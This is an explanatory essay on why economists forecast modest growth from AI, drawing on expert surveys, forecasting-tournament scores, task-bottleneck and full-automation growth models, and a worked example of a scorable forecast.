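The economists' overall forecast could be low because they think rapid progress is unlikely, or because they think it would not change growth much. Their median growth forecasts for the late 2040s were 2.0 percent if progress is slow, 2.8 percent if moderate and 3.5 percent if rapid. Weighting these by the scenario probabilities gives

(0.386 × 2.0) + (0.474 × 2.8) + (0.140 × 3.5) = 2.6 percent

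This is close to their overall forecast of 2.5 percent, so the answers are consistent. The figures need not match exactly because they are based on medians, which can differ from averages. For example, if three people forecast 2, 2 and 5 percent, the median is 2 percent but the average is 3 percent.

The result is mostly due to the small effects the economists expect, even from rapid progress. If they were certain of rapid progress, their weighted forecast would rise by only one percentage point, to 3.5 percent. If they gave it a 50 percent chance and reduced the other two probabilities in proportion, the forecast would be 3.0 percent.

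The difference between economists and AI experts also comes mainly from their growth forecasts for each scenario, rather than from how likely they thought each scenario was. The AI experts' median growth forecasts for the three scenarios were 2.6, 4.0 and 5.3 percent. Weighting those forecasts by the economists' probabilities gives an average of 3.6 percent, compared with 2.6 percent when the economists' own forecasts are used. Weighting the economists' forecasts by the AI experts' probabilities still gives 2.6 percent. These calculations are rough, especially for the AI experts, whose own figures average 3.7 percent although their median overall forecast was 3.0 percent.

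### Jobs if progress is rapid

The economists allowed for some people losing their jobs to AI and not finding others. They expected labor force participation in 2050 to be 59.2 percent if AI progress is slow and 55.0 percent if it is rapid. In an adult population of about 270 million, that difference is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues rounded to 10 million. But the economists expected an unemployment rate of 5 percent with slow progress and only 6 percent with rapid progress. That rate counts only people who are looking for work, so they must have expected most of the additional people without jobs to stop looking. Together, their median forecasts imply that about 52 percent of adults would have a job if progress is rapid, compared with 56 percent if it is slow.

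The economists' overall forecast for labor force participation, 58.3 percent, is nearly four points below the Congressional Budget Office's projection for the late 2040s. AI explains little of that gap, because their forecast assuming slow AI progress is also almost three points below the projection.

The economists' forecasts for particular occupations resemble the pattern of earlier waves of automation. They expected clerks, machine operators and assemblers to lose jobs by 2030, and assuming rapid AI progress barely changed their ranking of occupations. They expected rapid progress to cut skilled trades and industrial work from about 13 to 8 percent of the labor force by 2050 and leave white-collar work at about 20 percent. Superforecasters expected white-collar work to fall to 16 percent, and AI experts to 18. The economists' forecasts for individual occupations showed no relationship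 to Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of exposure to language models. This suggests that many economists were not reasoning from what language models can do, though their forecasts are not necessarily mistaken, since exposed occupations can grow and the rapid scenario includes capable robots.

The economists' policy preferences also fit the usual expectation that displaced workers will find other jobs. About 72 percent supported a large retraining program, which helps only if there are other jobs to train for. Only 14 percent supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57 percent of the public. Some economists, however, doubted that retraining could keep up with rapid AI progress.

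### Whether the dispute is about AI or economics

Tom Cunningham claims that the dispute is mainly about how capable AI will become. To test this, Karger and colleagues separated disagreement about AI's capabilities from disagreement about its economic effects.

Suppose two forecasters both expect growth of 4 percent if AI progress is rapid and 2 percent if it isn't. One gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and the other 50 percent, so their overall forecasts are 2.2 and 3.0 percent. They disagree only about how likely rapid progress is. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 30 percent chance and expect 2 percent growth without it, but one expects 2.5 percent growth with it and the other 6 percent. Their overall forecasts are about 2.2 and 3.2 percent, and the difference comes entirely from how much they think rapid progress would raise growth.

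Real forecasters differ in both ways and are also unsure of their own answers. The law of total variance divides up the spread in their forecasts:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

Karger and colleagues then split each term into individual forecasters' uncertainty and differences between forecasters. The table shows each part's share of the variance in the economists' forecasts.

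| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty about what happens in a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about what happens in a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Individual uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

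Most of the variance in economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The rest comes from disagreement among them. For growth in 2030, about 98 percent of that disagreement is about the economic effects of AI, and 2 percent is about how likely rapid AI progress is. The results for AI experts are similar.

The last row is tiny partly because these economists expected AI to have small effects. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 7 to 20 percent would change the overall forecast by only 0.13 points if rapid progress added one point to growth, compared with 1.3 points if it added ten.

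The method also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. It combines the slow and moderate scenarios, although the economists differed widely over which was more likely. A quarter gave slow progress a chance below 17 percent, and a quarter gave it 60 percent or more. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios in 2030 differ by only 0.6 points, so this disagreement accounts for a gap of about a quarter of a point between optimists and pessimists about AI. That is probably too little to overturn the result. Economists may also have imagined different machines when they read the same description. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

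The survey is strong evidence about why economists disagree with one another, but weaker evidence about the public dispute that Cunningham described, in which some people in the AI industry expect growth of up to 30 percent a year. Few people with such views took part, and the AI in the survey's rapid scenario may be less capable than the AI they have in mind. Still, Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also attributes much of that dispute to disagreement about economics. Coey argues that economists expect a few tasks that AI cannot speed up to hold back the rest of the economy, and that people in the AI industry expect these bottlenecks to matter much less.

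### The reasons economists gave

Besides slow adoption, the economists mentioned an aging population, falling immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. One wrote that "power plants and robots need to be built first." Several doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10 percent a year, since none ever has. Some thought that rapid progress could even reduce GDP if huge numbers of people stopped working or if it led to unrest or war. Many explained their forecasts for total factor productivity (TFP) by pointing out that AI needs expensive data centers, so part of any gain in labor productivity would come from more capital per worker and would not raise TFP.

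Slow adoption explains the 2030 forecasts better than it explains the forecasts for the late 2040s. In the rapid scenario, the machines exist by 2030, so companies have at least 15 years to adopt them before the later period begins. Productivity growth picked up about 15 years after personal computers began to reach offices. An economist who still expects only 3.5 percent growth in the late 2040s must also expect something else to limit growth, such as bottlenecks or a shrinking workforce.

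Many economists also relied on historical growth rates, which were the most important reason behind the superforecasters' predictions. This is often sensible; in 1997, 2001 and 2004, the long-run average would have predicted productivity growth better than professional forecasters did. But the survey displayed past data prominently, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to those figures. Historical averages are also least informative about the rapid scenario, because no past technology could do most human work.

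Respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh the obstacles. Karger and colleagues report that some of them doubted US GDP would still be a useful measure if that happened.

### Earlier attempts to settle the disagreement

In 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change entered a forecasting tournament. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2100. According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the median superforecaster initially gave this a 5 percent chance and the median AI expert 25 percent. The participants then read each other's arguments and could earn rewards for predicting what the other group would say. Afterward the superforecasters' median had fallen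 to 2.5 percent, while the AI experts' was still 25 percent.

The organizer, the Forecasting Research Institute, later tried again with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance at 20 percent, and the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Each side studied the other's case for 20 to 80 hours over two months, until it could summarize the arguments to the other side's satisfaction. They also looked for events before 2030 that would do the most to change their minds. The two groups' forecasts still did not converge. Debate had also failed to bring the sides together in the earlier exercise on growth.

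The Asterisk essay concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak evidence, so people reasonably stay close to what they already believed. The same economic model can produce explosive or ordinary growth, depending on assumptions that nobody can yet check.

### Who underestimated AI

Some of the tournament's other questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores 38 of the 172 questions. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to AI results that had happened by mid-2025.

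| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, but both groups underestimated it. Both overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat simple rules such as assuming no change or extending the current trend.

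In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored more recent forecasts against 18 months of progress. Most forecasters on one panel expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person three hours, with 80 percent reliability. It reached that level in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although nobody had formally validated the result when he wrote. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

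Forecasts over shorter periods have sometimes been much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40 percent for the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The same forecasters underestimated AI's score on a hacking test by 20 points.

This evidence doesn't show that economists' growth forecasts are too low. Todd scored superforecasters, AI researchers, company heads and himself, mostly on what AI can do, which is only the first thing an economic forecast has to estimate. Even the revenue forecasts he checked are weak evidence about GDP. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The companies had passed $100 billion by July, so the forecast was clearly too low, but $100 billion is only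 about 0.3 percent of US GDP.

Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters did not expect large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. So far, people who underestimated AI could still be roughly right about the economy. An analyst at Open Philanthropy found a similar pattern in an earlier set of forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, where forecasters underestimated AI's test scores but somewhat overestimated economic indicators.

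Economists gave rapid AI progress a 14 percent probability, which now looks low, and a higher probability should raise their growth forecast. But by their own figures, even certainty of rapid progress would raise the forecast for 2025–29 only from 2.5 to 3.3 percent. Todd's scores do not test whether economists are right about how much rapid progress would increase growth.

### Whether economists are the outliers

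Economists' overall forecasts do not fit the idea that training in economics makes people underestimate AI's effects, which would lead economists to forecast less growth than other groups. For 2025–29, all four groups' medians are within 0.1 points of each other, and for the late 2040s the economists match the superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, the skeptics about explosive growth were also mainly superforecasters, whom the organizers had chosen for their accuracy, not for training in economics.

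The charge has more support in the rapid scenario, where the economists' growth forecast was the lowest of the four for both periods. In February 2026, Karger and colleagues put some of the same questions to another group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel's median economist expected growth of 4.0 percent in the late 2040s if progress is rapid, compared with 3.4 percent for superforecasters, 5.5 percent for computer scientists and 6.0 percent for AI experts. Economists therefore forecast higher growth than superforecasters in this panel, but in both samples they forecast much lower growth than the people who work on AI.

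The most optimistic AI experts and economists also differed widely, which the medians don't show. In the main survey, a quarter of AI experts expected growth of 10 percent or more in the late 2040s if progress is rapid, while a quarter of economists expected 4.5 percent or more.

Economists may rely too heavily on the past, or people who chose to work on AI may expect too much of it. The survey results are consistent with either explanation. The agreement on overall growth shows that forecasts of modest growth are not peculiar to economists. It is only weak evidence that those forecasts are right, because every group saw the same historical data and could have made the same mistake.

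### Signs of changing opinion

The median economist on LEAP gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the median in the main survey. Yet the overall growth forecast for 2025–29 was 2.5 percent in both samples, which again suggests that the probability of rapid progress has little influence on economists' forecasts. For the late 2040s, the forecast was 3.0 percent on LEAP and 2.5 percent in the main survey. The samples contained different people, so these differences do not prove that anyone changed their mind.

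Repeated surveys of the same panel are better evidence. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact when surveyed in April and May 2026 than they had nine months earlier. The experts include AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers as well as economists.

In July 2026 a large group of economists signed a four-sentence public warning organized by Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, according to Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The statement says that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, bringing large-scale job losses as well as major gains in living standards. Reuters' *Over 200 experts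 call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026) counted 15 Nobel laureates among more than 200 signers, who also included computer scientists and technology executives.

The statement is consistent with the survey because it describes what AI may do without giving probabilities. An economist who expects 2.5 percent growth and gives rapid progress a 14 percent chance could sign it. Economists also chose whether to sign, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of what the typical economist thinks. But the statement shows that many leading economists, a group almost absent from the survey, take the possibility of a very large effect seriously enough to ask governments to prepare for it.

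Acemoglu has not moved in that direction. Fortune (2026) reported in August that he still saw little evidence of wide AI adoption outside coding, and pointed to customer service and manufacturing, where employment had barely changed. He also said that he and Brynjolfsson, who expects much larger productivity gains, agree on many things.

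## Forecasting AI that could do most work

No past machine could do most of the work people do, including research. To forecast the effects of AI that could, economists must either extrapolate from technologies that did part of that work or rely on theory. Extrapolation usually gives growth of a few percent a year, while some theoretical models give growth without limit.

### Whether past technologies are a fair comparison

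The Stanford economist Charles Jones argues for learning from the past in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). As Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes it, the case has roughly these premises:

- US income per person has grown about 2 percent a year, on average, since 1870.
- Inventions over that period included electric power, engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet, and some of them also made research more productive.
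- None of them seems to have changed the long-run growth rate.
- AI will affect growth in much the same way.

Jones accepts the last premise only for the next decade or two. He thinks growth could eventually pass 5 percent a year if AI takes over nearly all the work people still do. He finished the article before Anthropic approached him about a job, which he started on June 30, 2026, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation.

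The 2 percent average is accurate, but growth before the Industrial Revolution was far slower. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI argued that large accelerations are therefore close to a historical norm. If growth rose from 0.1 to 2 percent a year, it increased twentyfold, and another twentyfold increase would bring it to 40 percent. It also rose by 1.9 percentage points, and another rise of that size would bring it to about 4 percent. History does not show which calculation is right, but the first is very sensitive to the early growth rate, which nobody knows precisely. If that rate was 0.05 percent, the first calculation gives 80 percent, while the second still gives about 4.

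Besiroglu also pointed out that poor countries have often grown by more than 10 percent a year while catching up with rich ones. Those cases show that an economy can build and reorganize that quickly. They are weaker evidence about the United States, which has no richer country to copy.

The premise that earlier inventions left growth unchanged is also mostly right. A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, and its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. But computers took over only some tasks, so this evidence applies to machines that leave plenty of work for people.

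The last premise is the weakest. When earlier machines took over some tasks, people moved to others, but the comparison between workers and horses suggests that people may eventually have no other tasks to move to. AI that could also do the remaining tasks and find new ideas would remove the reason that pattern held. Until then, AI will do some tasks well and others badly, as earlier machines did. Past technologies are therefore a reasonable guide to the next several years, but a poor one to an economy in which machines can do nearly everything.

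Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimated in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. If so, automation has been the main source of growth for decades without speeding it up, which supports expecting AI to continue this pattern. But they relied on ChatGPT to list the tasks and estimate when machines took them over. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines may have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people did, instead of at least 3.6.

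### How a few tasks can hold back the rest

The main theoretical reason to expect modest growth is that most products require several kinds of work. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one kind can make up for less of another. If a product needs two equally weighted tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, output is

*Y* = 1 ÷ (½ × 1/*A* + ½ × 1/*B*)

where *A* and *B* are the amounts of each task. Suppose a builder needs drawings (*A*) and construction work (*B*), and starts with one unit of each, so output is 1. If AI makes drawings unlimited, 1/*A* falls to zero and output rises to 2*B*, or 2. An infinite improvement in half of the work only doubles output.

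The result also depends on what the people who made the drawings do next. If one worker made the drawings and another did the construction, and the first now helps with construction, *B* rises to 2 and output rises to 4. If the first worker stays idle, output stays at 2.

Jones and Tonetti use a more general version. If tasks that account for a share *s* of all costs become unlimited, and the elasticity is σ, output is multiplied by

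(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Unlike the approximation from Hulten's theorem, this formula can handle very large savings. The table shows the increase in output for different elasticities.

| Tasks that become unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of costs | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work, a third of costs | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
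| Half of all costs | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Forecasts depend heavily on the elasticity, which economists do not know well. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 as their main estimate in January 2026 and 0.3 in March. By July they were using 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that disputes their conclusions. These changes reduced the predicted gain from automating all cognitive work from 50 percent in January to 11 percent in July.

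The formula also assumes that nothing else changes, so the displaced office workers stay idle. They could instead move into the remaining jobs. If they did those jobs as well as the people already there and made up half of the workforce by pay, the gain from automating cognitive work would be 48 percent instead of 19 percent at an elasticity of 0.3.

### When machines can do every task

If machines can also do the construction work, and build more machines, no scarce human task holds output back. Output then depends only on the stock of machines, *K*, and on how much each dollar of machines produces in a year, *B*:

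*Y* = *BK*

growth rate = share of output invested × *B* − share of machines that wears out

Suppose companies invest 20 percent of output, 5 percent of machines wear out each year, and a dollar of machines produces 40 cents of output a year. Growth is then 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year. It rises to 11 percent if better machines produce 80 cents, and to 27 percent if they produce $1.60. Today, each extra machine adds less output than the last because there are only so many people to work with them, a limit that disappears when machines need no people.

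Machines that do research add another feedback loop, because more output pays for more research, which improves the machines. Suppose this loop is strong enough for the growth rate to double every time output doubles. Starting from 2 percent a year, the first doubling of output takes 25 years, the next takes 12.5 and the one after that about 6. Output becomes infinite after 50 years, which is impossible, so the model stops being realistic before then. The example still shows that explosive growth can start slowly.

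The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed models of this kind in 2020 and grouped them by whether AI automates goods production, research or both. Growth in those models ranges from ordinary to explosive, depending largely on how well machines can substitute for people and how much research they can do. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), Trammell argued that economists can infer little from theory alone about how full automation would affect measured growth. Measured growth gives more weight to products people spend more on. If people keep shifting their spending to new products that are still scarce, GDP may grow modestly while living standards rise much faster.

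In *Explosive Growth from AI* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave three reasons why growth could accelerate if AI could broadly replace human labor. First, investment could expand an AI workforce, as it does the stock of machines, so doubling all inputs while improving technology would more than double output. Second, that workforce could grow much faster than a human population. Third, automating many tasks within a few years would produce a burst of growth even without lasting acceleration. They examined nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks and slow automation, and concluded that none decisively rules out a roughly tenfold acceleration. This is a good argument against calling explosive growth impossible, but it does not establish how likely it is.

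Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in a later model exceeds 30 percent a year once machines have taken over roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Much of the apparent conflict with Jones and Tonetti could come from the elasticity, which is about 0.6 in Epoch's model. If tasks that account for 60 percent of costs become unlimited within five years, the formula above implies that output quadruples with an elasticity of 0.6, adding about 32 percentage points a year to growth. With an elasticity of 0.2, output rises by 26 percent, adding less than 5 points a year. Epoch AI called the model's growth over the first five years far too aggressive to be plausible.

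Jones and Tonetti's model combines bottlenecks with machines that help produce ideas. They ran it forward under two assumptions about how fast machines improve, and marked the numbers in their March draft as preliminary. In both cases, people get 0.5 percent better at each task every year. Machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people in the first case, as they have across American business. In the second, they improve 9.5 points faster, as in the computer industry.

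With ordinary improvement, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. For about 75 years, the economy follows almost the same path whether machines eventually take over every task or people always keep a few, so economists could not tell from that period's data which would happen.

If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In the March version of this case, growth starts at 4.2 percent, roughly double the actual rate, so the economy does not appear to be on this path yet. Jones presented updated simulations in May 2026 in which growth reaches about 13 percent in 2040. The National Bureau of Economic Research published a later version of the paper in November.

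### Four to five percent or double digits

Predictions of double-digit growth are common in the AI industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has mentioned 10 to 15 percent a year, and one of the company's researchers has suggested planning for an economy that doubles. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) replied in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, published in September, that 4 to 5 percent a year is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, and their baseline is higher than the growth the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected even with rapid AI progress.

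Moll and Imas suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, and then choosing a growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows 4.7 percent a year. One that grows 16.6 percent a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. This is a useful check on careless predictions, but it can't rule out an outcome just because it sounds incredible.

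Their main argument is that double-digit growth requires several things to happen together:

- Companies automate quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, and do not shift to personal services or to products that need scarce land and materials.
- Enough buyers exist for the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
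- AI automates research so thoroughly that technology improves explosively.

The five conditions are not independent. AI that can automate research would probably also help design better robots, which would speed up automation elsewhere. If each condition had a 50 percent chance, all five would occur about 3 percent of the time if they were independent, and 50 percent of the time if they always occurred together. Moll and Imas give no probabilities and say they are not making a forecast, so their list shows where a prediction could fail but not how likely it is to fail.

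Double-digit growth doesn't always require the whole list, either. In Jones and Tonetti's fast case, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 even though people still do some of the work. They present that case as an extreme, but 2040 is within Moll and Imas's 15 years.

Bayesian Investor, replying to Jones and Tonetti in July, makes the most direct case for faster growth. He or she predicts that general-purpose robots will match a typical person at physical work by about 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040. The reply argues that bottlenecks will then come from constraints such as energy, not human labor, and that Jones and Tonetti's data end too early to show what general-purpose AI has changed.

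The number of robots needed is a serious obstacle to this forecast. Replacing a tenth of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States would take 8 million robots if each replaced two people. American factories installed only 38,000 robots in 2025, and factories worldwide had 5 million. Robot makers could expand quickly, especially if robots helped build robots, but production would have to grow hundreds of times over within a few years. The robot forecasts of the 1980s failed at this stage because even robots that worked sold slowly.

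Coey also objects that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve machines across all tasks, when companies have strong reasons to aim research at whatever is holding them back. The model also has no AI workers whose numbers can grow separately from other capital. Adding targeted research and a separate AI workforce would probably speed up growth in the model, though Coey has not modeled by how much.

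Adoption could also be faster than Moll and Imas expect. In *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues project that 23 percent of US firms will use computer vision to automate work by 2035. Those firms would employ 60 percent of workers, because large companies can spread the cost of training a system over more work. The projection covers only one kind of AI, and a firm can use computer vision without automating most of its jobs.

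On balance, the case against double-digit growth is strong for the next five to ten years, when most physical work will still need people. It is much weaker for 2040, because it then depends on how quickly companies can make capable robots, which none of these models can predict.

### Slow adoption and workers who move

Forecasters predict more growth if they expect displaced workers to find other jobs, and less if they expect slow adoption. The table shows how many percentage points a year AI adds to growth in the earlier example, where it does all cognitive work and the elasticity is 0.3.

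| | Automation takes 10 years | Automation takes 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers stay idle | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Displaced workers do the remaining work | 4.0 | 1.0 |

If growth would otherwise be 2 percent, the highest of these figures raises it to about 6 percent. In this example, growth stays in single digits even if adoption is fast and workers move easily, because physical work remains a bottleneck. Whether growth is closer to 2 or 6 percent depends on how fast adoption is and how easily workers move.

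Jones and Tonetti's simulations assume that everyone displaced from one task moves to another, so unemployment cannot slow growth. If many people could not move, growth would be slower than Jones and Tonetti predict and the harm to workers much greater. Economists who expect both slow adoption and easy reallocation could therefore be wrong about both. These errors would partly cancel in a growth forecast, but both would lead economists to underestimate job losses.

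If machines can do every task, where displaced workers go no longer affects total output, but it does affect their incomes. In Jones and Tonetti's full-automation case, all income eventually goes to the owners of capital, and everyone else would need a share of that capital or help from the government. Slow adoption could delay this outcome by decades.

### Writing a forecast that someone can score

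Forecasts of advanced AI should treat capability, adoption and effects separately, as Lee recommends, and should give probabilities. The scenarios by Korinek and colleagues are useful for comparing assumptions, but they don't include probabilities, so we can't score their accuracy as forecasts.

Moll has publicly bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. Moll would win with annual growth of either 3 percent or 14 percent, so the bet does not test whether 4 to 5 percent is a good baseline.

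The numbers in the following example are illustrative. The ranges are meant to contain the outcome 80 percent of the time, and the forecaster settles all three questions on March 31, 2030.

| Part | Question | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | By the end of 2029, will a robot on sale in the United States rewire a room in an old building without help and pass inspection in at least nine of ten independent trials? | 10% chance |
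| Adoption | What share of US work hours will generative AI assist in the last quarter of 2029, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey? | 8–25% |
| Effect | How fast will US nonfarm business labor productivity grow, on average, from the last quarter of 2026 to the last quarter of 2029, according to BLS? | 1.2–4.0% a year |

The capability question tests a disagreement. Jones and Tonetti say people will probably still be rewiring renovated buildings for several decades, while Bayesian Investor expects AI to be better than people at such work by about 2030, wherever it matters for growth. If nobody runs the trials, the answer counts as no.

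The forecaster should also publish dated checkpoints. If the share of AI-assisted hours keeps growing in a straight line, it will reach about 8.5 percent in the last quarter of 2027. A much higher figure would be an early sign that the adoption range is too low. A robot that passes five of the ten trials by the end of 2027 would be a reason to raise the 10 percent estimate.

For the capability question, the score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A lower score is better. A forecast of 10 percent scores 0.01 if the robot fails and 0.81 if it succeeds, while 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

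For an 80 percent range, a standard rule is

score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the outcome falls outside it

Again, a lower score is better. The rule penalizes a range too wide to be informative, and penalizes a narrow range that misses the outcome much more. A reasonable baseline for productivity growth is 1.2 to 3.0 percent a year, which is Furman's average of 2.1 percent since 2019, plus or minus 0.9 points for the ordinary variation in a three-year average.

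If productivity grows 2.2 percent a year, the forecast scores 2.8 and the narrower baseline does better, at 1.8. If productivity grows 3.6 percent, the forecast still scores 2.8, but the baseline scores 1.8 + (10 × 0.6), or 7.8. Allowing for an AI boom therefore worsens the score by 1.0 if none comes and improves it by 5.0 if one does. If those were the only two possible outcomes, the wider range would score better on average only if the chance of a boom was more than one in six.

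A forecaster who thinks productivity depends heavily on the robot result can publish a second range that applies only if the robot passes. The forecaster should score the forecast again in 2035, because BLS revises its productivity figures.
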